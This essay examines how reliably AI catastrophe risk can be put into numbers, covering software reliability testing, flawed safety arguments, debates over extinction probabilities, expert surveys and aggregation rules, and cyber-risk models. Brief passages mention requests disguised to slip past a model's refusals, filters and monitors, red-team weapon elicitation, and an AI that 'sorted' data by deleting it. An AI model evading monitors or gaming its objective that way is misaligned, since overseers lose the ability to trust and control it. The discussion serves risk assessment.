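Engineers ran into these limits decades ago with the software that flies aircraft. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), by the NASA researchers Butler and Finelli, considers a system that must have no more than a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. A system that just meets this requirement fails about once in 10 billion hours. With 10,000 copies running side by side, the first failure would take 114 years on average to appear, and one failure isn't enough for a reliable estimate.

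They then checked the usual shortcuts. One is to fix each bug as it appears, plot how the failure rate falls, and extend the line. For one program, the line reached the target after 23 bugs, but the last of them would take about 340,000 years to appear.

Another approach is to have several teams write the program separately and let the versions vote. Suppose each version fails once in 100,000 hours. If the versions fail independently, two of them will fail together only about once in several billion hours. But programmers tend to make mistakes in the same hard places. In an experiment by Knight and Leveson, 27 versions of a program ran on a million inputs and failed together far more often than independence would predict. If the true rate of joint failure were one in 10 million hours, a century of testing would probably show none, and an engineer who assumed independence would underestimate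 the rate by a factor of more than 300.

AI developers make the same assumption if they multiply the miss rates of their safeguards. Suppose a model's own refusals, a filter on its inputs and a monitor on its outputs each miss one dangerous request in 1,000. Multiplying those rates gives a combined miss rate of one in a billion. But a request disguised well enough to get past the model may well get past the filter and the monitor too.

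Littlewood and Strigini (1993) show in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that if all you know about a system is that it has run for some number of hours without failing, there is a 50:50 chance that it will run for as many hours again. Anyone who wants even odds of a billion further hours without failure therefore needs to have seen a billion already, or to have had strong reasons for confidence before testing began.

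A developer's good record is one such reason, but it adds less than people hope. If a method has produced n products that all met the standard, and nothing else is known, the chance that the next one will is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten safe models in a row, there is still a one-in-12 chance that the eleventh isn't safe (1 − 11/12). Even this figure depends on the new model resembling the earlier ones, which is hard to claim when the developer is selling it on its ability to do things the old ones couldn't.

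Despite these results, tests can support some small numbers. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, showed that engineers can measure software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all. Butler and Finelli calculated that if a system handles one input a month and each test takes a tenth of a second, 16 days of testing is enough to reach their target. A chatbot is more like this system than like an autopilot, because a computer can send it 3 million prompts fairly quickly.

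Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, returned to the subject after about twenty years and complained that people were quoting them for fixed numerical limits they had never proposed. Cheap computing had made far longer tests possible, they wrote, and the remaining doubt was increasingly about whether the testing equipment and the method of judging the answers could be trusted. The same doubt now applies to AI. In practice, another AI model has to grade the 3 million answers, and if it never recognises one kind of harmful answer, more tests won't reveal it.

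Kaur proposes making the tests more informative instead of longer. In an example with invented rates, a team of experts can get a dangerous model to help with a weapon 90% of the time, and an acceptably safe model 10% of the time. If the team tries and fails, the odds that the model is dangerous fall by a factor of nine, which takes a 50% chance down to 10%. If a second team, working independently, also fails, the chance falls to about 1%. To measure the first rate in practice, a developer has to test the team on a model known to have the dangerous ability. Kaur says that laboratories routinely build such models but almost never publish how often their testers succeed with them. A buyer of risk figures could ask for that rate, though it supports only a statement about what a model can do, not about how much harm will follow.

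### The chance that the analysis is wrong

When the risk is too small for any test to detect, the figure has to come from an argument, and the argument may contain a mistake. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, give a formula for taking this into account. Let X be the catastrophe and A the case in which the argument is sound, and read the upright bar as "given that":

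P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

A safety report gives only P(X | A), the risk if its argument is sound. Suppose that risk is one in 10 million. Readers think there is a 1% chance that the analysis has a serious flaw, and that the risk would be one in 1,000 if it did. The first term of the formula is 0.0000001 × 0.99, or about one in 10 million. The second is 0.001 × 0.01, or one in 100,000. The total is about one in 100,000, which is about 100 times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a flaw.

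Ord and colleagues collected evidence that serious mistakes occur at least 1% of the time in some careful work, which makes a 1% chance of a flaw seem reasonable. Hospital staff get the dose of a drug wrong about 1–2% of the time. One estimate is that 0.1–1% of papers in medicine and biology would be retracted if every journal got the same scrutiny as the top ones, and many flawed papers never need retracting. In 1954 the designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test expected a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because their model left out a reaction involving one form of lithium.

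Their main case is the worry that a particle collider might destroy the Earth. The safety analysis for a collider at Brookhaven, in New York State, put the chance of one such disaster below one in 500 million per year of operation. It relied partly on the fact that the Moon and stars have survived billions of years of similar collisions caused by cosmic rays. If each of the argument's roughly 30 steps had a one-in-10,000 chance of a mistake, the chance of at least one mistake would be about 0.3%, more than a million times the limit the analysis reported.

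The argument did have a flaw. Tegmark and Bostrom pointed out in 2005, when the collider had been running for five years, that people can only ever find themselves on a planet that has survived, so the Earth's survival is weaker evidence of safety than it looks. They corrected the argument and got a risk below one in a trillion a year, which was lower than the earlier figure. A flaw in a safety argument therefore doesn't mean that the activity is dangerous, so the formula needs both the chance that the argument is flawed and the risk if it is.

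Few readers can estimate that risk well, but they can use the formula to work out how low it would have to be for the stated figure to hold. With a 1% chance of a flaw, a stated risk of one in 10 million is roughly right only if the risk given a flaw is well below one in 100,000. Whoever offers the figure should have an argument that the risk is that low. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) quotes a physicist who, in a talk about a later collider, put the chance of disaster at less than 1 in 10⁴⁰. No chain of human reasoning is reliable enough to support that number, although the collider may well be safe.

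The best way to bring the total down is to add a second argument that would still hold if the first one failed. Physicists did this when they studied whether the newer collider could make dangerous black holes. They argued first that any black hole would evaporate. If it didn't, they argued, it would almost certainly keep an electric charge, and charged black holes made by cosmic rays would already have destroyed the Earth. If black holes were stable and had no charge, the dangerous kinds would have destroyed certain dense stars that astronomers can still see.

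The formula could also be used to justify banning everything, since nobody can be certain that dropping a pencil won't end the world. Ord and colleagues reply that nothing connects the pencil to the end of the world, so not dropping it is just as likely to cause the disaster and the two risks cancel out. That seems right, and it means that the risk assigned if an argument is flawed needs some justification too. The blogger titotal, in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, describes a friend who knows nothing about supervolcanoes and gives Yellowstone a 5% chance of a giant eruption within 50 years, because anything lower would feel overconfident. The scientific estimate is about one in 14,000. Reflective Altruism's *Epistemics (Part 10)* objects to the same habit in arguments about extinction, where a writer gives an unlikely claim "just a 1% chance" with no new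 evidence and then relies on the size of the disaster to make the risk seem important.

The formula changes large figures much less. If an analyst puts the risk at 10% and there is a 1% chance that the analysis is flawed, the answer stays between 9.9% and 10.9%, whatever the risk in the flawed case. But most arguments about AI takeover have more than a 1% chance of being flawed. If that chance is 50%, the answer could be anywhere from 5% to 55%. A company's claim that its model has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a catastrophe is therefore almost certain to be too low, while a p(doom) of 10% may be too high or too low.

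### The case against extinction probabilities

Princeton's Narayanan and Kapoor, in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, say that following the formula guarantees a guess, because no model can estimate the chance that it is wrong. They argue that a government that restricts people's freedom must be able to explain why, and to explain any probability it relies on. They don't object to companies or academics using extinction forecasts. They think a forecaster can convince a sceptic only by pointing to similar past cases, a theory, or a record of good forecasts, and that all three fail for extinction by AI.

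Motor insurers can estimate a probability from thousands of similar drivers, and choosing a different comparison group might change the answer by 20%. For extinction by AI, people have tried using the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents with mass deaths as comparisons. Narayanan and Kapoor think none of these is evidence about whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

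In *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation*, an article for the legal site Lawfare, Tokson (2024) replies that the parts of the story do have precedents. AI already beats people at chess and Go. Developers have seen systems pursue the wrong goal. One, for example, learned to sort data quickly by deleting it. Since humans came to dominate the planet, other species have been dying out at 100 to 1,000 times the earlier rate. Tokson would estimate a probability for each part and multiply the probabilities.

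The precedents show that each part is possible, which is more than Narayanan and Kapoor allow, but the precedents don't produce a usable number. If there are three parts and the evidence for each is consistent with any probability from 5% to 50%, the product lies between 0.0125% and 12.5%, a thousandfold range. The parts may also be linked. titotal recalls that in 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination by assuming a 50% chance of surviving each of several stages. But a candidate who survives the early stages is probably strong enough to survive the later ones, and Trump won the nomination.

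*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) replies differently, pointing out that the engineers who warned against launching the space shuttle Challenger had no large trials to go on either, and that risk managers often have to get rough probabilities from experts because a choice can't wait. Narayanan and Kapoor would accept part of this, since they say that the lack of past cases is a matter of degree. But the Challenger engineers knew the physics of their rocket and had seen earlier flights, while nobody has seen an AI takeover.

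Scientists can use theory to estimate the chance that an asteroid will wipe out humanity, although no human has seen it happen. Astronomers have recorded thousands of small impacts and can work out how often larger ones should occur, and physicists can use data from nuclear tests to help calculate how much dust would ruin the world's harvests. Narayanan and Kapoor see no equivalent for AI, where the unknowns are technical progress and how governments respond.

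titotal shows how badly this kind of extrapolation can go even with good data. Researchers have recorded more than 13,000 terrorist attacks over 50 years, and the number of deaths follows a neat curve. If you extend the curve to the whole human race, the chance of extinction by terrorism over the next 50 years is three in a billion. If the curve bends down very slightly beyond the data, the answer is 1,000 times smaller. A curve drawn from deaths caused by today's AI would be worse, because it would describe today's AI and the worry is about later systems.

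Forecasters reply that this standard rules out too much. There is no good theory of nuclear escalation either, and only one war in which nuclear weapons were used, but governments still have to weigh the risk of escalation against other dangers when they set budgets. A solid estimate for a very unlikely asteroid strike may be less useful to them than a poor estimate for something much more likely. This is a good reason to compare the risks, but it doesn't make the poor estimate more reliable.

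**A record of good forecasts.** Narayanan and Kapoor think that a long record of accurate forecasts, which might otherwise justify trusting a forecaster who can't explain a figure, doesn't do so for rare events. In their thought experiment, forecaster F always gives the true probability of an event, and forecaster G does the same but never goes below 1%. If the events range evenly from impossible to certain, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to be 95% sure that F's score is better under a common scoring rule, the logarithmic score, and about a trillion under another, the Brier score. So if one forecaster puts extinction at 1% and another at one in a million, you can't tell from their ordinary scores which to believe.

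This depends on the mix of questions. In the thought experiment, only one event in 100 has a true probability below 1%, so G's fault rarely matters. A contest made up only of very unlikely events would expose it much sooner. If G gives 1% to each of 300 independent events and none happens, the rule of three already gives reason to doubt G's figures. Such a contest would be feasible and worth running, though it would show only whether someone overrates rare events in general.

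Forecasters point to one-off events where their numbers helped. In mid-December 2021, users of the forecasting site Metaculus put the chance that Russia would invade Ukraine by the end of 2022 at 34%. By late January it was 45%, and on 11 February it jumped to 70%, while some commentators were still arguing that Russia wouldn't invade. The invasion began on 24 February. Forecasters also argue that people who keep being surprised by AI's progress deserve less trust when they call the risks hype. Narayanan and Kapoor already accept forecasts of wars and AI milestones, but they doubt that skill at these carries over to forecasting extinction, and the Ukraine forecasts can't settle that.

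Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the figures are too high. People who think AI could transform the world are more likely to go into AI research, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. The logarithmic score gives an infinite penalty to a forecaster who assigns zero probability to something that then happens, so a forecaster considering a wide range of probabilities has a reason to report the upper end. Other habits, such as assuming that the future will look like the present, make the figures too low. Narayanan and Kapoor mostly set these aside because they think the burden of proof is on whoever wants to restrict people's freedom.

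That last point is probably the real disagreement. Tokson thinks the principle behind it would strike down a large share of existing law. Regulators have long acted on risks they could only guess at, including climate change, pandemics and genetic modification. If a new technology carries a more than trivial risk of catastrophe, Tokson would choose the policy with the best worst case, a rule known as maximin, rather than wait for better numbers.

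Tokson is right about the history, which is a good answer to anyone who thinks regulation requires a probability, but it does little to support the probabilities themselves. A regulator who follows maximin needs to know only that the risk is more than trivial, not whether it is 2% or 20%. The regulator still needs a way to tell whether a risk passes that minimum, because otherwise any invented disaster would justify a ban. Tokson and *Big Bang, Low Bar* both answer that the probabilities experts give for AI are far from trivial, but those are the figures in dispute.

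Narayanan and Kapoor have a similar difficulty. They tell governments not to restrict AI development because restrictions are "likely to increase x-risk" (the risk of extinction or something as bad), which is a claim about a probability. One commenter on their essay pointed out that if the uncertainty is as deep as they say, it should undermine that claim too. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that fit a range of estimates and do some good even if the risk is negligible. The commenter wanted such policies to do some good if the risk is high, too.

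The exchange leaves extinction figures with little support as measurements. They can still show that many informed people are worried, and they can help two people find out where they disagree. If one says one in a million and the other says 10%, each can ask what event in the next few years would change the other's number. Even these uses have limits. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, baffled experts when she gave a p(doom) of 15% and called it optimistic.

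### Harms that people can count

Most objections to probability figures for extinction don't apply to figures for AI-assisted fraud or harmful chatbot answers. These harms have already happened, and forecasters learn within months how accurate they were, so people would soon notice if a group habitually guessed too high. Harms in between, such as an AI-assisted biological attack that kills thousands, have some related past cases but few forecasts that anyone has been able to score.

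*Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) scales measured failure rates up to the number of queries a model will get, and the totals depend heavily on what counts as a failure. In about 14% of cases, Google's open model Gemma didn't refuse but gave an answer that the graders didn't class as harmful. OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS produced gibberish about 6% of the time, and Gemma almost never did. All of these cases are failures under the broadest definition, but none are under the strictest, which counts only harmful answers. Forecasts of AI progress also depend on definitions. Metaculus users once gave a 96% chance that machines would match human intelligence before 2040, but the question defined a match by scores on graduate exams. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with the 96% but thought it meant little for policy.

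A measured rate also applies only to the version of the model and the group of users it was measured on. Littlewood and Strigini noted that the same operating system could be far more reliable at one site than at another, and that nobody knew how to convert one site's figure into another's. Repairs add further doubt because they can introduce new faults. A developer that finds one failure in 3 million prompts and retrains the model to remove it can't simply count the other 2,999,999 clean results for the new version, and has to run many of the tests again.

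## Getting a number by asking experts or forecasters

When nobody can count cases of a harm, the usual way to get a probability is to ask people who know the subject. Beard, Rowe and Fox (2024), in *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood of Existential Hazards*, reviewed 66 sources on threats to human survival. Of these, 45% relied at least partly on somebody's opinion, including every source that discussed AI.

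Expert elicitation is a structured process in which organisers choose the people, word the question, collect private estimates, let people discuss them, collect estimates again and combine the results. Many published figures were produced without some of these steps. Most surveys have no discussion, and informal estimates, such as those a contractor collected for the US State Department, leave out more steps. Any step can change the answer, sometimes by a factor of ten or more.

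### Choosing the people

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament with 169 participants. About half were specialists in AI, nuclear war, pandemics and related subjects. The rest were superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts in scored tournaments. The median superforecaster put the chance that AI will cause human extinction by 2100 at 0.38%, and the median AI specialist at about 3%.

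Part of that eightfold gap probably comes from the kind of people the specialists were, rather than from a disagreement about AI. The specialists' median for extinction by nuclear war was also about seven times the superforecasters' (0.55% against 0.074%), and the institute notes in *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* that people who gave high estimates for one danger tended to give high estimates for the others. About 42% of the specialists had been to a meetup of the effective altruism movement, parts of which treat preventing extinction as a priority, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. The specialists also dropped out more often (about 51% against 19%). One reader of the results suggested that those who took part were unusually open to unorthodox ideas, which might also make them readier to accept arguments about extinction.

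Beard and colleagues point out that superforecasters are much less accurate on questions more than a year ahead. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, argue that ordinary forecasting tournaments are poorly suited to existential risk because feedback on accuracy comes slowly and good proxies for the long-run outcome are hard to find.

The 2026 Delphi study asked only specialists. Saeri and colleagues recruited 272 people from 37 countries through invitations, referrals, professional networks and a self-nomination form. Of the 826 people whose invitations they could track, 163 took part. On average, the panel gave 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years, assuming business as usual. The definition of a catastrophe covered deaths, financial losses and intangible harms, such as the collapse of democracy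 worldwide.

Saeri and colleagues give several reasons for caution. Their experts had no track record as forecasters, and people who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be more worried than their colleagues. Each expert rated only the risks they knew about, which may be the ones that worry them most. This also meant that as few as 34 people rated some risks. Europeans and North Americans made up 79% of the panel. There is slight evidence that specialists don't always exaggerate their own subject. People's overreliance on AI ranked eighth when everyone chose three top worries from the full list, but only 20th in the severity scores, which came from people who knew about it.

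Readers can also use "18 of 24" to calculate an overall chance of catastrophe. If each of the 18 risks had a 10% chance and they were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe by 2030 would be 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or about 85%. Saeri and colleagues never asked for that figure, and they warn that the catastrophes are probably linked. The Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 panel also gives reason to doubt it. Its experts gave at most a one-in-four chance that by 2031 AI will cause an event that kills 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. The Delphi panel gave 21.5% to "dangerous capabilities" alone. The two panels' estimates are compatible only if the Delphi panel's 18 catastrophes are largely the same few events under different names, or if many of them are intangible harms.

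### Wording the question

The largest recorded effect of wording comes from a survey of the public that accompanied the 2022 tournament. People who answered in percentages gave a median of 5% for the risk of human extinction. When the question asked for odds in the form "1 in X", the median was 1 in 15 million. One reader suggested that this was because people mostly see percentages between 5 and 95 in daily life, and see odds for things like lotteries. Another suspected that examples of very rare events had pulled the odds answers down.

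A member of the institute's staff expected the effect to be smaller for the tournament's participants, since the specialists had already thought about the subject and superforecasters are used to probabilities. That is plausible, but a much smaller effect would still matter. The public's answers fell by almost six powers of ten. If experts' answers fell by a tenth as many, they would still drop to about a quarter of their original value.

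The AI Impacts survey of 2,778 AI researchers shows that specialists' answers also depend on how a question is worded. Their median probability of extinction or similar disempowerment was 5% under one wording and 10% under another that described a narrower event. The researchers also forecast when AI would match people at work, with one group asked about machines doing every task and another about the automation of every occupation. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) puts the difference between their median dates at more than 69 years, although the two events sound much alike.

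The exact wording of a question can decide whether a forecast comes true. The 2026 panel gave a 50% chance that the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. On 12 June, two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The suspension did not count because Anthropic had already released both models. Someone who saw the forecast summarised as "a 50% chance that a government restricts an AI model" would reasonably think that it had come true.

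Organisers can also misread their own question. The institute had to correct its first report on the panel, *Introducing LEAP*, because it had presented the answers to one question as the probability of a scenario. The question had asked what share of the panel would later agree that the scenario had come true, which is a different quantity. Someone who thinks a scenario has a 30% chance, and that everyone will recognise it if it happens, should answer that the most likely share is zero.

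The 2026 panel's forecasts of an AI catastrophe also depended on how fast AI progresses. The median expert forecast for 2100 was 10% under rapid progress and 2% under slow progress. For 2030, it was 1% under rapid progress and 0.08% under slow progress. Combining these forecasts into one figure requires a probability for each speed of progress.

### Private estimates

People should write down their own estimates before they hear anyone else's. The reason to ask many people is that their errors should partly cancel out, which can't happen if everyone copies the most senior person in the room. Beard and colleagues note that organisers often hand out surveys at conferences, where people can influence one another, and that anonymous online forms may not fully solve the problem in a field where most people know each other's views.

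The response format can push answers up or down. In the Delphi study, participants spread 100 points over five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. This let them express uncertainty that a single number would have hidden. But someone with five boxes to fill may put a few points in the last one out of habit, and each point is a 1% probability. That might help explain why all 24 risks, including exposure to toxic content, came out above 5% for catastrophe, even with mitigations. A participant who believed the true chance was one in 10,000 would have had to put a hundredth of a point in the last box.

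Interviewers can also change answers. Beard and colleagues describe unpublished work by David Manheim, who asked infectious disease specialists about a natural disease that kills a billion people. At first they tended to dismiss the idea. Manheim pointed out that other natural events could be catastrophic, asked for a basic reason why a disease could not, and had them work out what properties it would need. By the end only one still called it impossible, and that person now gave the reason that public health measures would always stop it in time. Manheim got more useful answers this way, although a sceptic could say that repeatedly asking how a disaster might happen will raise the estimates.

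### Discussion and second estimates

Saeri and colleagues had their panel exchange reasons only in writing, over three rounds between September and November 2025, and 79% of the experts stayed to the end. In later rounds the form already contained earlier answers, which saved time but probably also made it easier to leave them unchanged. The IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate) instead lets people argue openly and then give their final estimates in private. However, open argument may split a group into camps and shift it towards the most extreme views.

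The 2022 tournament tested discussion on a large scale. Participants worked in teams for months and could earn money by persuading others, but few changed their minds. Some later blamed the format. One spent about 90 minutes on a single forecast about pandemics and often waited more than a week for comments, by which time they had forgotten the details. That participant's team had a dozen members, most with anonymous usernames.

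The institute then brought together a smaller group of 22 people who disagreed about AI for *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*. The concerned group, all specialists, put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%. The sceptical group, mostly superforecasters, put it at 0.12%, about 170 times lower. Existential catastrophe meant extinction or a collapse that would keep the population or the economy tiny for a million years. When the organisers asked instead about the death of more than 60% of humanity within five years, the concerned group's median was 32% and the sceptics' was 1%. The sceptics' figure rose about eightfold, so some of their confidence that a catastrophe was unlikely came from the extreme definition, but the groups were still far apart.

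More discussion might not have helped, because the two sides disagree mostly about the distant future. In the 2022 tournament, the people most and least concerned about AI agreed surprisingly well on 45 shorter-term questions. If both sides expect similar events over the next few years, those events will not show which side is right.

Second estimates also show how quickly a figure can go out of date, so a forecast needs a date attached. The institute asked its panel in summer 2025, and again in spring 2026, how important AI would be by 2040, on a scale where credit cards score 7, electricity 8 and agriculture 9. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 for experts and from 7.50 to 7.89 for superforecasters. The panel also forecast the length of software task, measured by how long a skilled person would take, that AI would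 complete with 80% success by the end of 2026. The median expert forecast was 3.4 hours. Three days before the survey closed, the testing organisation METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for an existing model.

### What scored forecasts can settle

By 2025, 38 of the 2022 tournament's 172 questions had known answers. The institute scored the forecasts on those questions in *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* Both superforecasters and specialists had underestimated AI progress. Superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance, and specialists 8.6%, to AI reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025, which it did that month. Across that question and three AI benchmarks, superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7% to what happened, and specialists 24.6%.

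This supports the specialists on AI progress, but there were only four questions, and they are not independent, because one unexpected jump in AI ability would settle them all the same way. Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and both overestimated progress in green technology. Individual forecasters did much better than educated members of the public, but did not beat a simple rule that extended the current trend.

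The scores are almost no help in deciding whom to believe on extinction, because the correlations between short-run accuracy and estimates of long-run risk were all close to zero. That weakens the case for Roger Cooke's well-known method, which refines a plain average by giving more weight to people who do well on test questions with known answers. The method has beaten a plain average in several studies, but Beard and colleagues object that nobody knows how skill at short-run forecasts relates to skill at long-run ones. Judging by the tournament, weighting people by their scores would not consistently favour either camp.

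The institute has also tried rewarding people for predicting what other participants would say, since these predictions can be scored before 2100. Those who predicted best gave lower estimates of catastrophe and extinction. They might have better judgement in general, but someone can predict other people's opinions well without being right about the world.

AI models might soon supply many of these forecasts. The institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* describes a benchmark on which the best systems roughly match the superforecasters' median. According to *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), however, professional forecasters on Metaculus were still ahead of individual AI systems in May 2026. Even if AI systems pull ahead, the evidence will come from questions that resolve soon, so forecasts of extinction will present the same difficulty.

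### Combining the answers

Suppose five experts put the chance of a catastrophe at 0.1%, 0.5%, 2%, 10% and 40%. Combining these into one number is called aggregation. The table shows the result under three common rules, and what happens if one expert changes their answer.

| Rule | Combined figure | If the lowest expert says one in a billion | If the highest expert says 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 2% | 2% | 2% |
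| Geometric mean of odds | 2.3% | 0.15% | 1.9% |
| Plain average | 10.5% | 10.5% | 6.5% |

The median is the middle answer. It depends on which side of the middle each answer falls, but not on how far away it is, so one careless or extreme answer has little effect. Using the median assumes that people's errors are independent and as likely to be too high as too low. If an expert with an outlying answer has the best information, the median discards what that expert knows.

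The median can also be unstable when a panel has two camps. If six of 11 panellists give the sceptics' 0.12% and five give the concerned group's 20%, the median is 0.12%. Replacing one sceptic with a concerned person raises the median to 20%, but raises the mean only from 9.2% to 11%.

The geometric mean of odds first converts each probability p to odds, p/(1 − p), so the five answers become 1 to 999, 1 to 199, 1 to 49, 1 to 9 and 2 to 3. Multiplying these and taking the fifth root gives about 1 to 42, or 2.3%. This method assumes that the experts are judging the same evidence with random errors that multiply the odds ("three times too high") rather than add or subtract percentage points.

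One advantage of the geometric mean of odds is that it doubles when new evidence doubles everyone's odds. The result is therefore the same whether the experts update before their answers are combined or the organiser updates the combined figure afterwards. The order does matter for the plain average, which gives 16% if the experts update first and 19% if the organiser updates the combined 10.5%. The geometric mean's weakness is that one person who writes down a tiny number without much thought can drag it down, as the table shows, and a single zero makes it zero.

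The plain average is right if one of the five experts has the correct probability and nobody can tell which. Each then has a one-in-five chance of being right, so each answer gets a weight of one fifth and the overall probability is 10.5%. Eight of those 10.5 percentage points come from the expert who said 40%, so the result depends heavily on whether that person deserves a fifth of the weight. The average barely changes if the lowest estimate is one in a billion instead of one in a thousand.

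Some evidence supports combining answers by the median. In the 2022 tournament, the median forecast was more accurate than the typical individual by about one standard deviation, a large improvement. But that was on short-run questions, and it doesn't show that the median beats the other two rules for very small probabilities. For a one-off decision where the experts hold rival theories, the plain average is easier to defend, since ignoring the expert who said 40% amounts to assuming they are wrong.

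A headline such as "experts put the risk at 2%" rarely includes the rule, and "experts put the risk at 10.5%" would describe the same five answers just as accurately. If a regulator's limit were 5%, the choice of rule would decide whether the risk was acceptable. Likewise, the 5% and the 14.4% quoted earlier from the AI Impacts survey are the median and the mean of the same answers. Neither figure shows how widely researchers disagreed. Depending on the wording, between 37.8% and 51.4% of them gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction, according to *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025).

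The Forecasting Research Institute mostly reports medians for catastrophe, while the Delphi study reports means, so their figures would differ even if the two panels had given identical answers. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the public summary of the Delphi study, gives as its first takeaway that 18 of 24 risks "carry ≥10% probability of catastrophic outcomes". The word "mean" appears only further down, in a chart caption. A risk can have a mean of at least 10% even if most of the panel put it far below that, as with the five experts, three of whom said 2% or less. Saeri and colleagues have published their data, so anyone can check how many of the 18 risks would still reach 10% using medians.

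### How one survey gave both 18.7% and 1.6%

Alex Bates wrote *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* for a contest held by the Future Fund, a charitable funder. The fund estimated a chance of about 15% that AI would cause a catastrophe once it was as capable as people, and said that an estimate of 3%, for example, would greatly change its plans. Bates surveyed 42 people interested in AI risk, of whom 14 described themselves as at least marginally expert. They gave a probability for each of six steps towards an out-of-control AI permanently disempowering humanity. The average answers were 97.2%, 72.8%, 62.5%, 85.1%, 57% and 87.2%, which multiply to 18.7%. When Bates asked for the overall probability directly, the average was 23.2%.

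Bates's headline figure, however, was 1.6%. To get it, Bates had a computer pick one respondent's answer at random for each of the six steps, multiply the answers, and repeat this 5,000 times. Bates then took the geometric mean of the results. About half of the results were below 3%, and around 5% of them were 50% or higher. The results are lopsided because one low answer makes the whole product low. Four steps at 60% followed by one at 10% give about 1.3%, and no later step can raise that, because no probability is above 100%.

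The plain average of the 5,000 simulated results must be close to 18.7%, because the average of the products equals the product of the averages when the steps are drawn independently. Nearly all of the fall to 1.6% therefore comes from the rule chosen to summarize the results. If each result were the true risk for a real planet, about 935 of the 5,000 planets would suffer a catastrophe, while someone who relied on the 1.6% figure would expect 80.

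Bates concedes that people could dispute whether 1.6% gives fair betting odds, and prefers to say that "it is more probable than not" that the risk in our world is below 3%. But the 5,000 results are mixtures of 42 people's opinions, so their spread reflects differences of opinion rather than differences between possible worlds. The mixing also assumes that the answers to different steps are unrelated. Someone who thinks AI will be hard to align may also think it will be hard to contain, and Bates admits that the method handles such links badly. A smaller problem is that Bates changed answers of 0% to 1%, since a geometric mean can't handle a zero, so the result depends partly on a guess about what those people meant.

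Bates's advice to funders holds up better than the headline figure. If the risk might be either tiny or enormous, research to find out which could save far more money than it costs, and the survey suggests where to look. The self-described experts gave a 75.9% chance that a misaligned AI would grow powerful enough to disempower humanity, compared with 57% for the whole group. The difference on that one step accounts for nearly all of the gap between their overall estimates. A single figure, whether 1.6% or 18.7%, would not have shown this.

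## Getting a number from a risk model

A risk model breaks a harm down into a chain of events, assigns a number to each event and calculates the overall risk from those numbers. Bates's six-step survey was a simple example. SaferAI, an AI risk management non-profit, has built nine more detailed models, which estimate how much AI could increase the damage from different kinds of cyberattack. A 1975 study of nuclear reactor accidents inspired the approach, and SaferAI presents its models as a first attempt for others to criticise.

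### Frequency times success times damage

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* estimates the expected yearly damage from a type of attack by multiplying four numbers: how many groups carry it out, how many times each group tries in a year, how likely an attempt is to succeed, and how much damage a success does. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applies this method to nine scenarios, and examines most closely one in which criminal groups extort ransoms from small companies.

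The figures in this example are invented. If 100 groups each make ten attempts a year, 5% of attempts succeed and each success does $500,000 of damage, there are 50 successful attacks and $25 million of damage a year. If AI then attracts 20 more groups and raises attempts to 15 per group, the success rate to 8% and the damage per success to $600,000, there are 144 successful attacks and $86.4 million of damage a year. None of the four inputs rose by more than 60%, but the total damage more than tripled.

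The $25 million is the baseline, the risk without AI. SaferAI took its baseline numbers from police and government agencies, security companies and the press, mostly from the years before criminals used AI widely, and an expert checked each model. To test this review, the team falsified three of the 12 probabilities it sent to one reviewer, who objected to all three. That is reassuring, but it tested only one person, and no reviewer can make up for missing data. The share of attempts that succeed is especially hard to find out because attackers seldom talk about their failures and companies often hide attacks.

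SaferAI next estimates what AI adds. Nobody can measure this directly, so it uses benchmark scores as indicators. It considered more than 20 cybersecurity benchmarks and kept Cybench, which has 40 hacking puzzles, and BountyBench, which has 40 real software flaws. From each it chose five tasks of increasing difficulty. Experts then estimated how likely the criminals would be to succeed at a given step with help from an AI system that could reliably do a particular task but nothing harder.

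Once the experts have answered, anyone can use a new system's scores to get an estimate without convening the panel again. But solving the benchmarks' puzzles is only loosely related to committing crimes. Neither benchmark measures how well a system can deceive people, and some experts told SaferAI that the task they were shown had little to do with the step they were judging. The method also can't distinguish a system that can only just do every task from a far more capable one. Murray and colleagues' figures for "state of the art" AI describe the systems of late 2025, the best of which solved 12.5% of BountyBench.

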